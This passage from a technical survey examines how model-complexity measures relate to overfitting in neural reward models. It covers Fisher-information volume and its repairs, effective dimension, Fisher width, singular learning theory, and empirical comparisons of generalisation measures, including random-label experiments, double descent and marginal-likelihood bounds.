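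Neural networks have many such redundancies. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU and halving those leading out leaves the network's output unchanged, so each hidden unit adds at least one flat direction. Low-rank fine-tuning has the same structure as abx because it multiplies two thin matrices. With rank 8, multiplying one matrix by any invertible 8 by 8 matrix and the other by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, this makes 64 of the 32,768 directions flat.

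In the small example, fixing b at 1 removes the redundancy. Redundancy is harder to remove in networks because the number of flat directions varies with the parameter values. Low-rank fine-tuning normally starts with one of the two thin matrices at zero. Changes to the other matrix then have no effect, so 16,384 directions are flat instead of 64. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, give the example of two hidden units. Raising one unit's outgoing weight and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the output unchanged only while their incoming weights are identical. They call the number of directions that do affect the output the local dimensionality of the network. It equals the rank of the Fisher information.

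### Infinite volume

A linear head trained on comparisons has a finite Fisher volume because the Fisher information falls quickly as the reward differences grow. If a model instead predicts a numerical rating as wx with a fixed amount of noise, the Fisher information is the same for every w, so the integral of its square root over all w is infinite. Sun and Nielsen study networks with this kind of output and note that the volume may diverge.

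The volume can also be infinite for comparisons if the same rewards recur at different parameter settings. Suppose the reward difference for a single pair is sin(w). As w increases, the reward difference swings between −1 and 1, and each swing adds 0.96 to the Fisher volume. Over all values of w, the volume is infinite, even though the model has fewer distributions than one with an unlimited reward difference, whose volume is π. Restricting w to a finite range makes the volume finite, but doubling that range doubles the volume and adds no distributions.

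### More parameters than comparisons

Even a model without redundant parameters has flat directions if there are fewer comparisons than parameters. For example, if a linear head has two weights and the only comparison has z = (1, 2), raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the reward difference unchanged. Each comparison adds at most one to the rank of the Fisher information, so the rank cannot exceed the number of comparisons. The three-layer network from the first section has about 590,000 parameters for 10,000 comparisons, so at least 98% of its directions are flat at every parameter setting.

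We could instead average the Fisher information over all the comparisons a developer could have collected. This can remove the flat directions caused by a lack of data, but Rissanen's formula still doesn't give a usable estimate. For this network, the first term, (k/2) ln(n/2π), is about 2.2 million nats, while no model of 10,000 labels can have a complexity above 6,931 nats. The logarithm of the Fisher volume would have to be close to minus 2.2 million to compensate, and a 1% error in either number would be about 22,000 nats, which is larger than the whole range of possible complexities.

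For a linear head, one can avoid flat directions by measuring the surface that the predictions trace out inside a cube. This also works for a network in principle, since the set of possible predictions does not depend on how the network is parameterized. But if the network can give each comparison any reward difference, this set is the whole cube, regardless of the architecture.

### Saturation and bounded rewards

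The exact complexity has the same problem. A network that can fit every labelling of 10,000 comparisons has the maximum complexity, 6,931 nats, whether it has half a million parameters or two billion. Repeated pairs, or responses that recur in several pairs, lower this maximum, but it still depends only on the set of comparisons, so the exact complexity can't be used to distinguish between networks flexible enough to reach it.

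Limits on the rewards do change it. Suppose training keeps every reward difference between −B and B. No label can then have a probability above σ(B), so no labelling of n comparisons can have a likelihood above σ(B)ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ labellings, so the sum C is at most (2σ(B))ⁿ and

complexity ≤ n ln(2σ(B)).

A network reaches this limit if it can set each reward difference to B or −B independently, as the labels require.

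| Largest reward difference (B) | Highest probability of a label | Nats per comparison | Nats for 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 488 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.22 | 2,191 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.38 | 3,799 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.57 | 5,662 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 6,864 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.69 | 6,931 |

The architecture does not appear in this table. Two networks that are flexible enough to reach the limit B on the rewards differ in complexity only if the developer trains them with different limits. A developer can enforce a limit by passing the rewards through a function that levels off. More often, the limit comes indirectly from a weight penalty or from stopping after one pass through the data, so B is unknown until training ends.

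The limit does affect overfitting, at least when measured by loss. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer response A and the training set has one label for the pair. A network that assigns probability 0.99 to whichever label it was trained on has an average loss of 1.94 on new people's labels, counting both training labels that match the majority and those that don't. With B = 1, the average is 0.73, which is much better but still worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5.

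Accuracy does not improve. The network gives the higher reward to whichever response won in the training data, so for any B above zero it gets every training label right and makes the same mistakes on new labels. In the table, the complexity falls from 6,931 to 488 nats while the generalisation gap in accuracy stays the same.

### Adding a constant to the Fisher information

The simplest repair for a zero determinant is to add a small constant ε to each entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information. For r = abx, the determinant then becomes

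ε · (ε + p(1 − p)z²(a² + b²)),

which is always positive. But the result depends heavily on ε. Each flat direction multiplies the volume by √ε, so lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 2.3 nats off its logarithm. The three-layer network has at least 580,000 flat directions, so the same change takes off about 1.3 million nats.

Cheema and Sugiyama (2020), in *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects*, choose the constant ε by analogy with communication channels. They study linear regression on k random features with normally distributed noise, and limit the squared length of the weights to P. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is P divided by the variance of the noise, and they set ε = k/SNR. The part of the volume that depends on the data then stops growing once k exceeds the number of observations, n, and is at most (n/2) ln(1 + SNR).

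They hoped to explain why models with far more parameters than data can still predict well. The volume of a ball of fixed radius shrinks towards zero as its dimension grows, so they argue that the limited space for the weights can offset the usual penalty on the number of parameters. This does not work for the regularised volume, because ε also grows with k. Putting Stirling's approximation for the volume of the ball into their formula shows that the two effects cancel. What remains is

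(k/2) ln n + (the part that depends on the data) − ½ ln(πk).

The first term is the BIC penalty, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The repair removes the zero determinant but keeps this penalty, which already made large networks look too complex to generalize.

Sun and Nielsen also add a constant to the diagonal, and they weight the parameter settings by a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Very large weights then contribute almost nothing, so the volume is finite as long as the Fisher information has an upper limit. If the Fisher information is the same everywhere, their penalty simplifies to

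½ Σ ln(1 + n s² λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information, which measure how strongly the predictions change along independent directions. The constant ε drops out. A flat direction has an eigenvalue of zero and adds ln 1 = 0, so redundant parameters cost nothing.

This is a sensible penalty, but its size depends on s. Doubling s adds up to 0.69 nats for each direction that is not flat. If there are as many such directions as comparisons, the doubling can add as much as the maximum complexity of the labels. The penalty also depends on how the developer parameterizes the model, so it loses the invariance that made the Fisher volume attractive. If the Fisher information varies, evaluating part of the formula requires the best-fitting parameters, and finding those requires training.

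Sun and Nielsen also argue that extra parameters can make a network simpler, which they call negative complexity. They get this result through a further approximation, dropping a term that depends on s and expanding the logarithm around the average eigenvalue, but no term in the sum above can be negative. They did not test the criterion on trained networks, and they write that it "does not serve the purpose of practical model selection".

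### Effective dimension

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, ask how many parameters matter at the resolution that n observations allow. They cover the parameter space with cells whose sides shrink like 1/√n and define

effective dimension = 2 ln(average of √det(Id + (n/2π) F̂(θ))) / ln(n/2π).

The average runs over all allowed parameter settings, Id is the identity matrix, and F̂ is the Fisher information rescaled so that its eigenvalues average 1 over the parameter space. A direction counts only if its eigenvalue is well above 2π/n. With a smaller eigenvalue, the whole range of the parameter fits into one cell.

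Suppose a model has two parameters, but only one affects its predictions, and that effect is equally strong at all parameter values. The rescaled eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The effective dimension is 1.26 for 100 comparisons and 1.09 for 10,000, and it approaches 1 as the number of comparisons grows. In small neural networks, Berezniuk and colleagues found that the effective dimension stayed considerably below the number of parameters even with many observations, because the eigenvalues differed so much.

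In *The power of quantum neural networks* (2020), Abbas, Sutter and colleagues used the measure to compare quantum and ordinary networks. They replaced n with γn/ln n, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1, to prove a bound on the generalisation gap. They also proved that for large n the effective dimension approaches the highest rank that the Fisher information reaches at any parameter setting. For r = abx, this limit is 1, which is correct. Their main theorem requires a Fisher information without flat directions. They acknowledge that ordinary networks often have flat directions, so they extended the bound to cover such networks.

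Computing this global effective dimension requires the compared items and a range for each weight, but no labels or training. However, rescaling the eigenvalues discards information that matters for overfitting. Suppose two reward models are identical except that a constant factor limits the reward differences to ±0.1 in one and ±0.001 in the other. Their effective dimensions are almost the same, because the factor cancels in the rescaling. But by the formula for bounded rewards, the first model can have a complexity of 488 nats for 10,000 comparisons, and the second only 5.

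*A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024) presents a later variant, which first divides the parameter space into regions and then covers each region with smaller cells suited to its Fisher information. The resulting measure is a weighted average of the effective dimension and the number of parameters, so it again depends partly on the parameter count.

The global effective dimension averages over all allowed weights, although training reaches only a few of them. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a local version that averages over a small ball around the trained weights. The experiments used networks with two hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). As the networks became wider, the local effective dimension and the error on new images both fell. Replacing between 20% and 100%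 of the training labels with random ones raised both.

A measure of overfitting should behave this way, but the first result is weaker than it looks. Abbas and colleagues divided the local effective dimension by the number of parameters, and this ratio can fall in a larger network even if the effective dimension rises. Their bound on the generalisation gap also assumes that the centre of the ball is fixed before the data arrive, but training uses the data to find it. For a network of about 100,000 parameters and half a million examples, they calculate that the gap is at most 0.0013, which can't be true of a network that has memorised random labels. The local effective dimension also requires the trained weights, so it can't be computed before training.

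### Fisher width

Vu (2026), in *Fisher Width*, proposed a measure in June 2026 that avoids the determinant. It starts from a base point, which is one setting of the parameters, and a set T of possible changes to it. Fisher width stretches each change according to the Fisher information and measures how far the stretched set extends in a random direction, on average:

Fisher width = average over g of the largest value of g · G^(1/2)v, for v in T.

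Here G is the Fisher information at the base point and g is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. If T is a ball of radius R, the width lies between 0.80 and 1 times R√tr(G), where the trace tr(G) is the sum of the eigenvalues of G. Flat directions add nothing to this sum, so they aren't a problem here. The trace equals the average squared length of the gradient of the log-likelihood, so a developer can estimate it without building the whole matrix.

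When all the weights of a linear head are zero, every preference probability is 0.5. The trace of the Fisher information matrix is then a quarter of the average squared length of the feature differences, and Fisher width can be computed without labels. But it then measures only how large the features are and how far the weights may move, which the norm-based version of Rademacher complexity in the previous section already uses.

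At trained weights, the Fisher width can fall as overfitting increases. Vu shows that in logistic regression it shrinks towards zero as the predictions approach certainty, because p(1 − p) does, where p is the predicted probability. In an experiment on classifying handwritten zeros and ones, the width was 0.028 without a penalty on the weights and 8.25 with the strongest penalty. Such penalties are used to reduce overfitting, so a measure of how much noise a model can fit should have fallen. An overfitted reward model that has become certain of its training labels would also have a low Fisher width.

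Vu proves that, under certain conditions, the generalisation gap is at most proportional to the width divided by √n. On a ten-digit task with several sample sizes and penalties, all 28 average gaps lay below a line of this form. Vu fitted the line's slope to those same results, so they do not test how well the measure predicts the size of the gap. The proof also assumes that the Fisher information at the base point has no flat directions, and extending the theory to neural networks is still an open problem.

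### Singular learning theory

The repairs so far start from the Fisher information, which covers only very small changes in the parameters. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead starts from the volume of all parameter settings that give nearly the same predictions. A model is singular if different parameters can give the same distribution or if its Fisher information has no inverse.

Suppose that in r = abx both weights range from −1 to 1, and that people are evenly divided, so the correct product ab is zero. The settings with a product between −0.01 and 0.01 fill 5.6% of the square of possible weights, because only one of the weights has to be small. If the model instead had two independent weights that both had to be within 0.01 of zero, the acceptable settings would fill only 0.01% of the square.

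The theory describes how this volume shrinks as we tighten the tolerance. If the acceptable settings are those whose average loss is within ε of the best, their volume is approximately proportional to

ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. For a model without redundancy, the acceptable settings form an ellipsoid and λ is k/2. For r = abx, which has two parameters, λ is ½ instead of 1, and m is 2 if the correct value of ab is zero.

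*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains Watanabe's findings that λ ln n replaces (k/2) ln n as the leading term of a model's complexity, and that the expected generalisation error in Bayesian learning is about λ/n. Since λ cannot exceed k/2 and can be far smaller, a network with many parameters may still be simple.

Urdshals and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for description length. In their two-part code, a sender first describes one of the model's distributions and then uses it to encode the data. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite grid of distributions, spaced so that neighbouring ones are barely distinguishable with n observations. The length of the first part is the negative logarithm of the share of parameter space that gives nearly the chosen distribution. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the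 total extra length is

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that does not grow with n.

Geometric complexity counts each distinguishable distribution once, whereas this code gives a short description to any distribution that many parameter settings produce. In the abx model, an even split has a short description because many pairs of weights have a product near zero.

The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that no probability falls below some fixed positive number. For preference labels, the second assumption limits the reward differences, as in the formula for bounded rewards. The theorem also concerns a network of fixed size as the data grow without limit. Reward models usually have far more parameters than there are comparisons in their training data, so the remainder may be larger than λ ln n.

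Prediction is also difficult because λ depends on what people prefer. Suppose the reward difference is a(bz₁ + cz₂), with weights a, b and c and features z₁ and z₂, as in a rank-1 correction. If people's preferences depend on the features, two combinations of the weights (ab and ac) have to be right, and λ is 1. λ falls to ½ if preferences don't depend on the features, because it is then enough for a to be close to zero. The family of models and the compared items are the same in both cases, so any measure computed without preference labels has the same value in both.

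### Learning coefficients and compression in language models

Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of network, mainly deep networks without nonlinear units. For other networks, researchers estimate a local learning coefficient, which describes the volume around one trained parameter setting w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of settings sampled near w* − loss at w*).

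The sampling procedure starts at w*, takes noisy training steps, and pulls the weights back if they move too far. The constant β controls how strongly it favours a low loss. In a model without redundancy, the average loss rises by k/(2nβ), so the estimate is k/2, which is the correct value. If many directions are flat, the weights can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is lower.

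Urdshals and colleagues tested whether this estimate tracks how far one can compress a network. They compared checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed each checkpoint by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of values, and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated learning coefficients needed more values. Within each model, this relationship was nearly linear (R² of at least 0.98) over a selected range of checkpoints. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave a similar but looser relationship.

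However, both quantities rise during training, so much of this correlation could arise without a direct link between them. Anything else that grows steadily from one checkpoint to the next would also correlate with compressibility. The straight-line fits also differ slightly from the theory, which predicts that the number of bits per weight should rise linearly with the learning coefficient. The lines fit the number of values, and the number of bits is the logarithm of that number.

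The estimated coefficients are also in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for networks with billions of parameters. By the formula in their paper, a coefficient of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would correspond to less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but even a choice between two values takes one bit. The estimates also change with β, and the only value of β that the theory justifies is too small for stable sampling. They therefore use the estimates mainly to compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end graphics chip.

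The theory is also hard to apply to reward models because it assumes independent data from a fixed source and, as Urdshals and colleagues note, does not yet explain what fine-tuning adds to a model. Estimating the local learning coefficient also requires parameters at a local minimum of the loss. A reward model reaches such a minimum only after training on preference labels, so the coefficient cannot predict overfitting before training.

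## Do flexibility measures predict how deep networks generalise?

A developer who can compute a flexibility measure for a neural network still needs to know whether it predicts the generalisation gap. Researchers have tested dozens of these measures against the performance of trained networks, mostly image classifiers. None of this evidence comes from reward models, but much of it concerns networks that fit noisy labels.

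### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on new ones.

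The generalisation gap was 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other, although the network, images and training procedure were the same. Any measure that doesn't use the labels therefore has the same value for both runs.

The networks fitted random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and about 90% with common safeguards against overfitting turned on. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks always fitted the whole training set, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

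They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n inputs with d features. Suppose 10,000 comparisons involve 20,000 different responses with 2,048 features each. Such a network with about 42,000 parameters can then give every chosen response a reward of 1 and every rejected one 0, whichever responses people chose. The small three-layer reward model from the first section has 14 times as many parameters, although its layers are arranged differently from the proof's.

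A network that can fit any labelling has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error is useless. This is still the accepted interpretation of the experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and that informative bounds must also account for factors such as the size of the weights, a prior, the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm.

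### Double descent

According to classical learning theory, a model should be too small to fit its training data perfectly. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) credits Belkin and colleagues with showing in 2019 that this advice can fail. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises as the model nears the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which it can fit all the training labels. Beyond the threshold the error falls again, and the largest models often have the lowest error. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

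Past the threshold, the training error is zero, so the test error equals the generalisation gap. In that range the gap shrinks as the number of parameters grows, which is the opposite of what a parameter count would predict.

Label noise makes the peak around the threshold higher, but *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found the same curve on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, without adding wrong labels. In the experiments with wrong labels, small networks fitted mostly the correct labels, while large networks also fitted the wrong ones and confidently misclassified inputs close to a mislabelled example. A reward model that behaved this way would misjudge responses similar to those in a mislabelled comparison.

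*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent in models trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers, across several activation functions, noise levels and optimisers. Bigger models generalised better once they were large enough to memorise all the wrong answers. Below that size, models often gave the correct answer even for mislabelled training examples, and their accuracy did not rise or fall consistently with size. In this range, the choice of regularisation, such as a weight penalty, may matter more than model size. Reward models trained for a single pass may resemble these smaller models, because they have little opportunity to memorise every label.

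One proposed explanation replaces the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) presents the hypothesis that more flexibility reduces test error when effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but can increase or reduce it when the two are close. By Cover's count, the effective complexity of a linear head with 4,096 weights would be about 8,200 comparisons if the labels were coin flips.

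Measuring this number for a deep network requires training the network on data sets of several sizes. The number depends on the labels and the length of training as well as on the architecture. The hypothesis also does not specify how far from the threshold is far enough.

### Large comparisons of measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set had 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained each network until its loss was about 0.01, then measured the gap between its training and test accuracy.

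They scored each measure by checking, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column of the table gives the score for networks that differ only in depth.

| Measure | Needs trained weights | All pairs (τ) | Only depth differs |
|---|---|---|---|
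| Number of parameters | No | −0.18 | −0.91 |
| VC dimension | No | −0.25 | −0.91 |
| Spectral bound | Yes | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Fisher–Rao metric | Yes | 0.08 | −0.55 |
| Path norm | Yes | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness | Yes | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| True gap with a little noise added | – | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The two measures that a developer could compute before training, parameter count and VC dimension, ranked more pairs of networks incorrectly than correctly. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps, but they have more parameters and higher VC dimensions.

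Of the measures in this comparison, the Fisher–Rao metric is the most closely related to geometric complexity. It uses the Fisher information to measure the size of the trained weights, and its overall score was close to chance. That is weak evidence about the Fisher volume, which covers all parameter settings and not only the trained one. A version of sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit to the training data, scored best.

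A good overall score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure of depth alone would score 0.36, almost as much as the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route through the network and adds up the results. They therefore also scored each measure on changes to one setting at a time and averaged those scores. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11, the path norm 0.31 and sharpness 0.52.

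Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging altogether. In their view, a theory of generalisation should work under every change it is supposed to cover, so they judged each measure by its worst case. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. For every measure, they found some change in the settings whose effect on generalisation it always predicted in the wrong direction.

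The worst case is a harsh test for someone who only wants a useful guide, and the results for single settings are more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but all of them had trouble predicting the effects of width and depth. Choosing a head or a rank for low-rank fine-tuning is more like choosing width or depth. Almost all the networks in these comparisons also fitted their training data nearly perfectly, which a reward model trained for one pass may not do.

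### Why no bound is tight for every source of data

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that better mathematics cannot solve this problem without further assumptions. The result covers any estimate of a model's error that uses only the training set, the trained model and the family of models it belongs to. If the family has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such estimate is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least 49% of combinations of training algorithm and data source.

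Suppose a network can fit every labelling of 10,000 comparisons, and a developer trains it on 5,000 of them. One training algorithm fits those 5,000 and also labels the other 5,000 correctly, so its error over the whole set is zero. Another fits the same 5,000 but labels the rest at random, so its error is 25%. If every labelling is equally plausible, the developer can't tell the two cases apart from the training set and the trained model. An error estimate of 12.5% is off by 12.5 points in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

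The theorem also covers label-free measures, because they use even less information. Held-out comparisons are exempt because they are new data from the same source.

Gastpar and colleagues also prove that, even when the training algorithm is known, its error cannot be easy to estimate on every kind of data if it learns some kinds well. A small training set from a source that suits the algorithm can look like one from a source that does not. Their example uses labels that depend on whether the number of certain features present is even or odd. They consider a class of deterministic algorithms that learn some of these rules, with training sets of at least six examples but no more than the number of features. For any estimate of such an algorithm's error, there is some rule on which the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of about a third.

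Both theorems allow any relationship between inputs and labels. People's preferences are more regular than that, so a measure could still work well for preference data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may not regard tightness for every data source as important, and they advise stating which data or algorithms a bound is meant for. For a reward model, this means assuming something about how preferences for one pair of responses relate to preferences for another.

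### Small changes in training

Measures computed on a trained network have a further weakness. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Changing only the optimiser or the learning rate barely affected the test error.

With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was again above 100,000 and then fell by four orders of magnitude. A researcher could therefore conclude that more data lowers the path norm, or that it has no clear effect, depending on a choice of optimiser and learning rate that hardly affects accuracy.

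With 10,000 training examples, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate also reversed the trend of the path norm as the share of wrong labels increased. Jiang and colleagues warn that varying the share of random labels changes the data artificially and can mislead. This objection is weaker for preference data, because real preference labels are noisy to different degrees.

Part of the problem is that many of these measures depend on the size of the weights. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that doubling a linear classifier's weights changes none of its decisions but raises any bound based on the weights' length. Zhang and Louis prove a similar result for networks with normalisation layers. A suitable schedule for the learning rate and the weight penalty changes the weights' overall scale at every step but leaves the network's predictions exactly the same. In their experiments, such a schedule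 raised the path norm by many orders of magnitude, but the test error hardly changed.

They also compared runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The path norm typically differed by a factor of about three between two such runs. The parameter count was the same, but Zhang and Louis note that it is a poor measure of complexity for deep networks.

Some measures are steadier but don't reflect differences in error between data sets. One, from a branch of theory called PAC-Bayes, compares the trained weights with a distribution chosen before training. It had almost the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, although the networks' errors on the three were very different.

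### How likely a random model is to produce the labels

A measure based on the marginal likelihood, the probability that a randomly drawn model produces the observed labels, did much better in the same tests.

Suppose there are two comparisons, each between a short and a long response. If we draw many reward models at random, their reward differences for the two pairs might follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. A random model that prefers the short response in one pair then usually prefers it in the other. If the response with the higher reward always wins, the probability of each combination of labels is:

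| Preferred in pair 1 | Preferred in pair 2 | Probability | Code length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Long | Long | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Short | Long | 0.07 | 2.63 |
| Long | Short | 0.07 | 2.63 |

Flipping one of two matching labels makes the data about six times less likely, a drop of about 1.8 nats in log probability. The drop is smaller if the winner is uncertain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, the probability is about 0.29 for the matching labels and 0.21 after a flip, a drop of only 0.3 nats. The result therefore depends on the reward scale the developer assumes.

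A measure that doesn't use the labels has the same value before and after the flip. For example, a network that can fit all four combinations has a parametric complexity of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whichever combination people choose.

The marginal likelihood also yields a limit on the error. If P is the marginal likelihood of n training labels, and we draw a model at random from those that fit all of them, then its error ε on new data satisfies

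−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1).

The small constants δ and γ are the allowed probabilities of an unlucky training set and an unlucky draw. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and both constants are 0.05. If the labels take 0.69 nats each to encode, a random model predicts them no better than coin flips, and the limit is 50%. At 0.3 nats each, the limit is 26%. If flipping 1,000 of those labels then added 1.8 nats per flipped label, the limit would rise to 38%.

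Zhang and Louis found that this bound rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels in a two-class version of FashionMNIST. The bound also ranked digits, clothing and photographs correctly by difficulty and tracked the fall in error with more data. In another test, they shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits. The ranges in the table cover different optimisers and stopping rules.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound |
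|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original order | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same shuffle for every image | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original order | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same shuffle for every image | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't affect a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but it makes ResNet-50 less accurate because ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels. The bound on the error reflects both results. It rises to about 50% when each image is shuffled differently, which destroys the useful information. When the error is low, the bound is several times too high, so it is better for comparing data sets than for predicting the size of the error.

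For this calculation, Zhang and Louis replaced each network with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of infinitely wide networks with random weights. This keeps the correlations between inputs fixed, whereas a real network can learn features during training that change which inputs it treats as similar. The bound is also the same for every optimiser, learning rate and length of training, so it cannot help a developer choose between them. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model instead of random weights, so the correlations would have to come from that model.

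### Which functions random networks favour

The correlation of 0.9 in the example depends on the architecture. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied this dependence in *Neural Redshift* by drawing random weights for many small networks and measuring the complexity of the resulting functions. Their measures included how quickly the output varies across the inputs and how well a standard algorithm can compress it.

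Networks with rectified linear units and random weights almost always produced simple, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and layer normalisation also favoured simple functions. Other activation functions, such as sine waves, favoured complex ones when the weights were large, as did layers that multiply signals together. Width did not affect how complex the functions were, even though a wider network has more parameters and can represent more functions.

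Transformers, the architecture behind language models, combine some parts that favour simple functions with others that favour complex ones. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens with untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the sequences were relatively easy to compress. Replacing GPT-2's activation function changed the complexity of the sequences much as it had changed complexity in the small networks.

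A network's preference for simple or complex functions carries over to training. On a task involving remainders after division, networks with rectified linear units fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples when the correct function varied quickly. Some networks that favour more complex functions succeeded in these cases. When both a handwritten digit and a band of colour in a picture predicted the answer, networks that favour simple functions relied on the colour. Response length could be a similar shortcut in preference data.

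Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards functions that vary slowly or quickly. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. They could train it, but it did not generalise. If a network has no bias among the functions that fit its training data, nothing makes training favour one that is also correct on new inputs.

Their experiments mostly used small networks with two inputs, and they don't rule out that gradient descent adds biases of its own. But they cite work by Chiang and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. The training algorithm may therefore contribute less to generalisation than researchers once assumed.

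### Random networks that fit the data

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that such networks can generalise even when they are much larger than necessary. They consider a network with W units per layer and D layers, and draw its weights uniformly at random from all those within a fixed range that fit the training data. Suppose a much smaller network, with w units per layer and d layers, could produce the correct labels. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error of the large network is then, with high probability, at most

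w·d·W·D / n.

A network with 1,000 units in each of 10 layers has about 9 million weights. If 10 units in each of 2 layers would be enough, the limit is about 200,000/n, so the large network needs far less data than its parameter count suggests. Doubling its width quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the limit.

The proof compares two volumes of parameter space. The large network can fit the data by using 10 units per layer to copy the small network and switching off the other 990. In each layer after the first, this restricts about 11,000 weights and biases. The remaining 990,000 weights can take any value because they carry signals from switched-off units. A single small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of the large network's parameter space.

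A network with an error of at least t fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−tn). With enough data, the networks that fit by luck therefore fill much less of parameter space than the copies of the small network. The share of parameter space that fits the labels is also the marginal likelihood, so the theorem shows how a simple explanation of the labels keeps the marginal likelihood from being very small. The local learning coefficient measures a related volume around one trained setting of the parameters.

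Earlier proofs of this kind, by Buzaglo and colleagues in 2024, required weights from a finite list of values and labels without errors. Madhow and Wang allow m of the labels to be wrong, provided the large network has some width to spare for memorising them. The limit becomes

W · (w·D + m) · d / n.

Here the error is measured against the correct labels, even though the network has to fit the wrong ones. In the example, w·D is 100, so 100 wrong labels double the limit. The limit is useful if wrong labels are rare. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the limit stops falling at around W times that share. At the 9.2% rate of opposite verdicts that Jha found in the easiest part of MultiPref, the limit exceeds 100% for any network more than about ten units wide. So the theorem guarantees nothing at the noise levels typical of preference data, though the actual error may be much lower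 than the limit.

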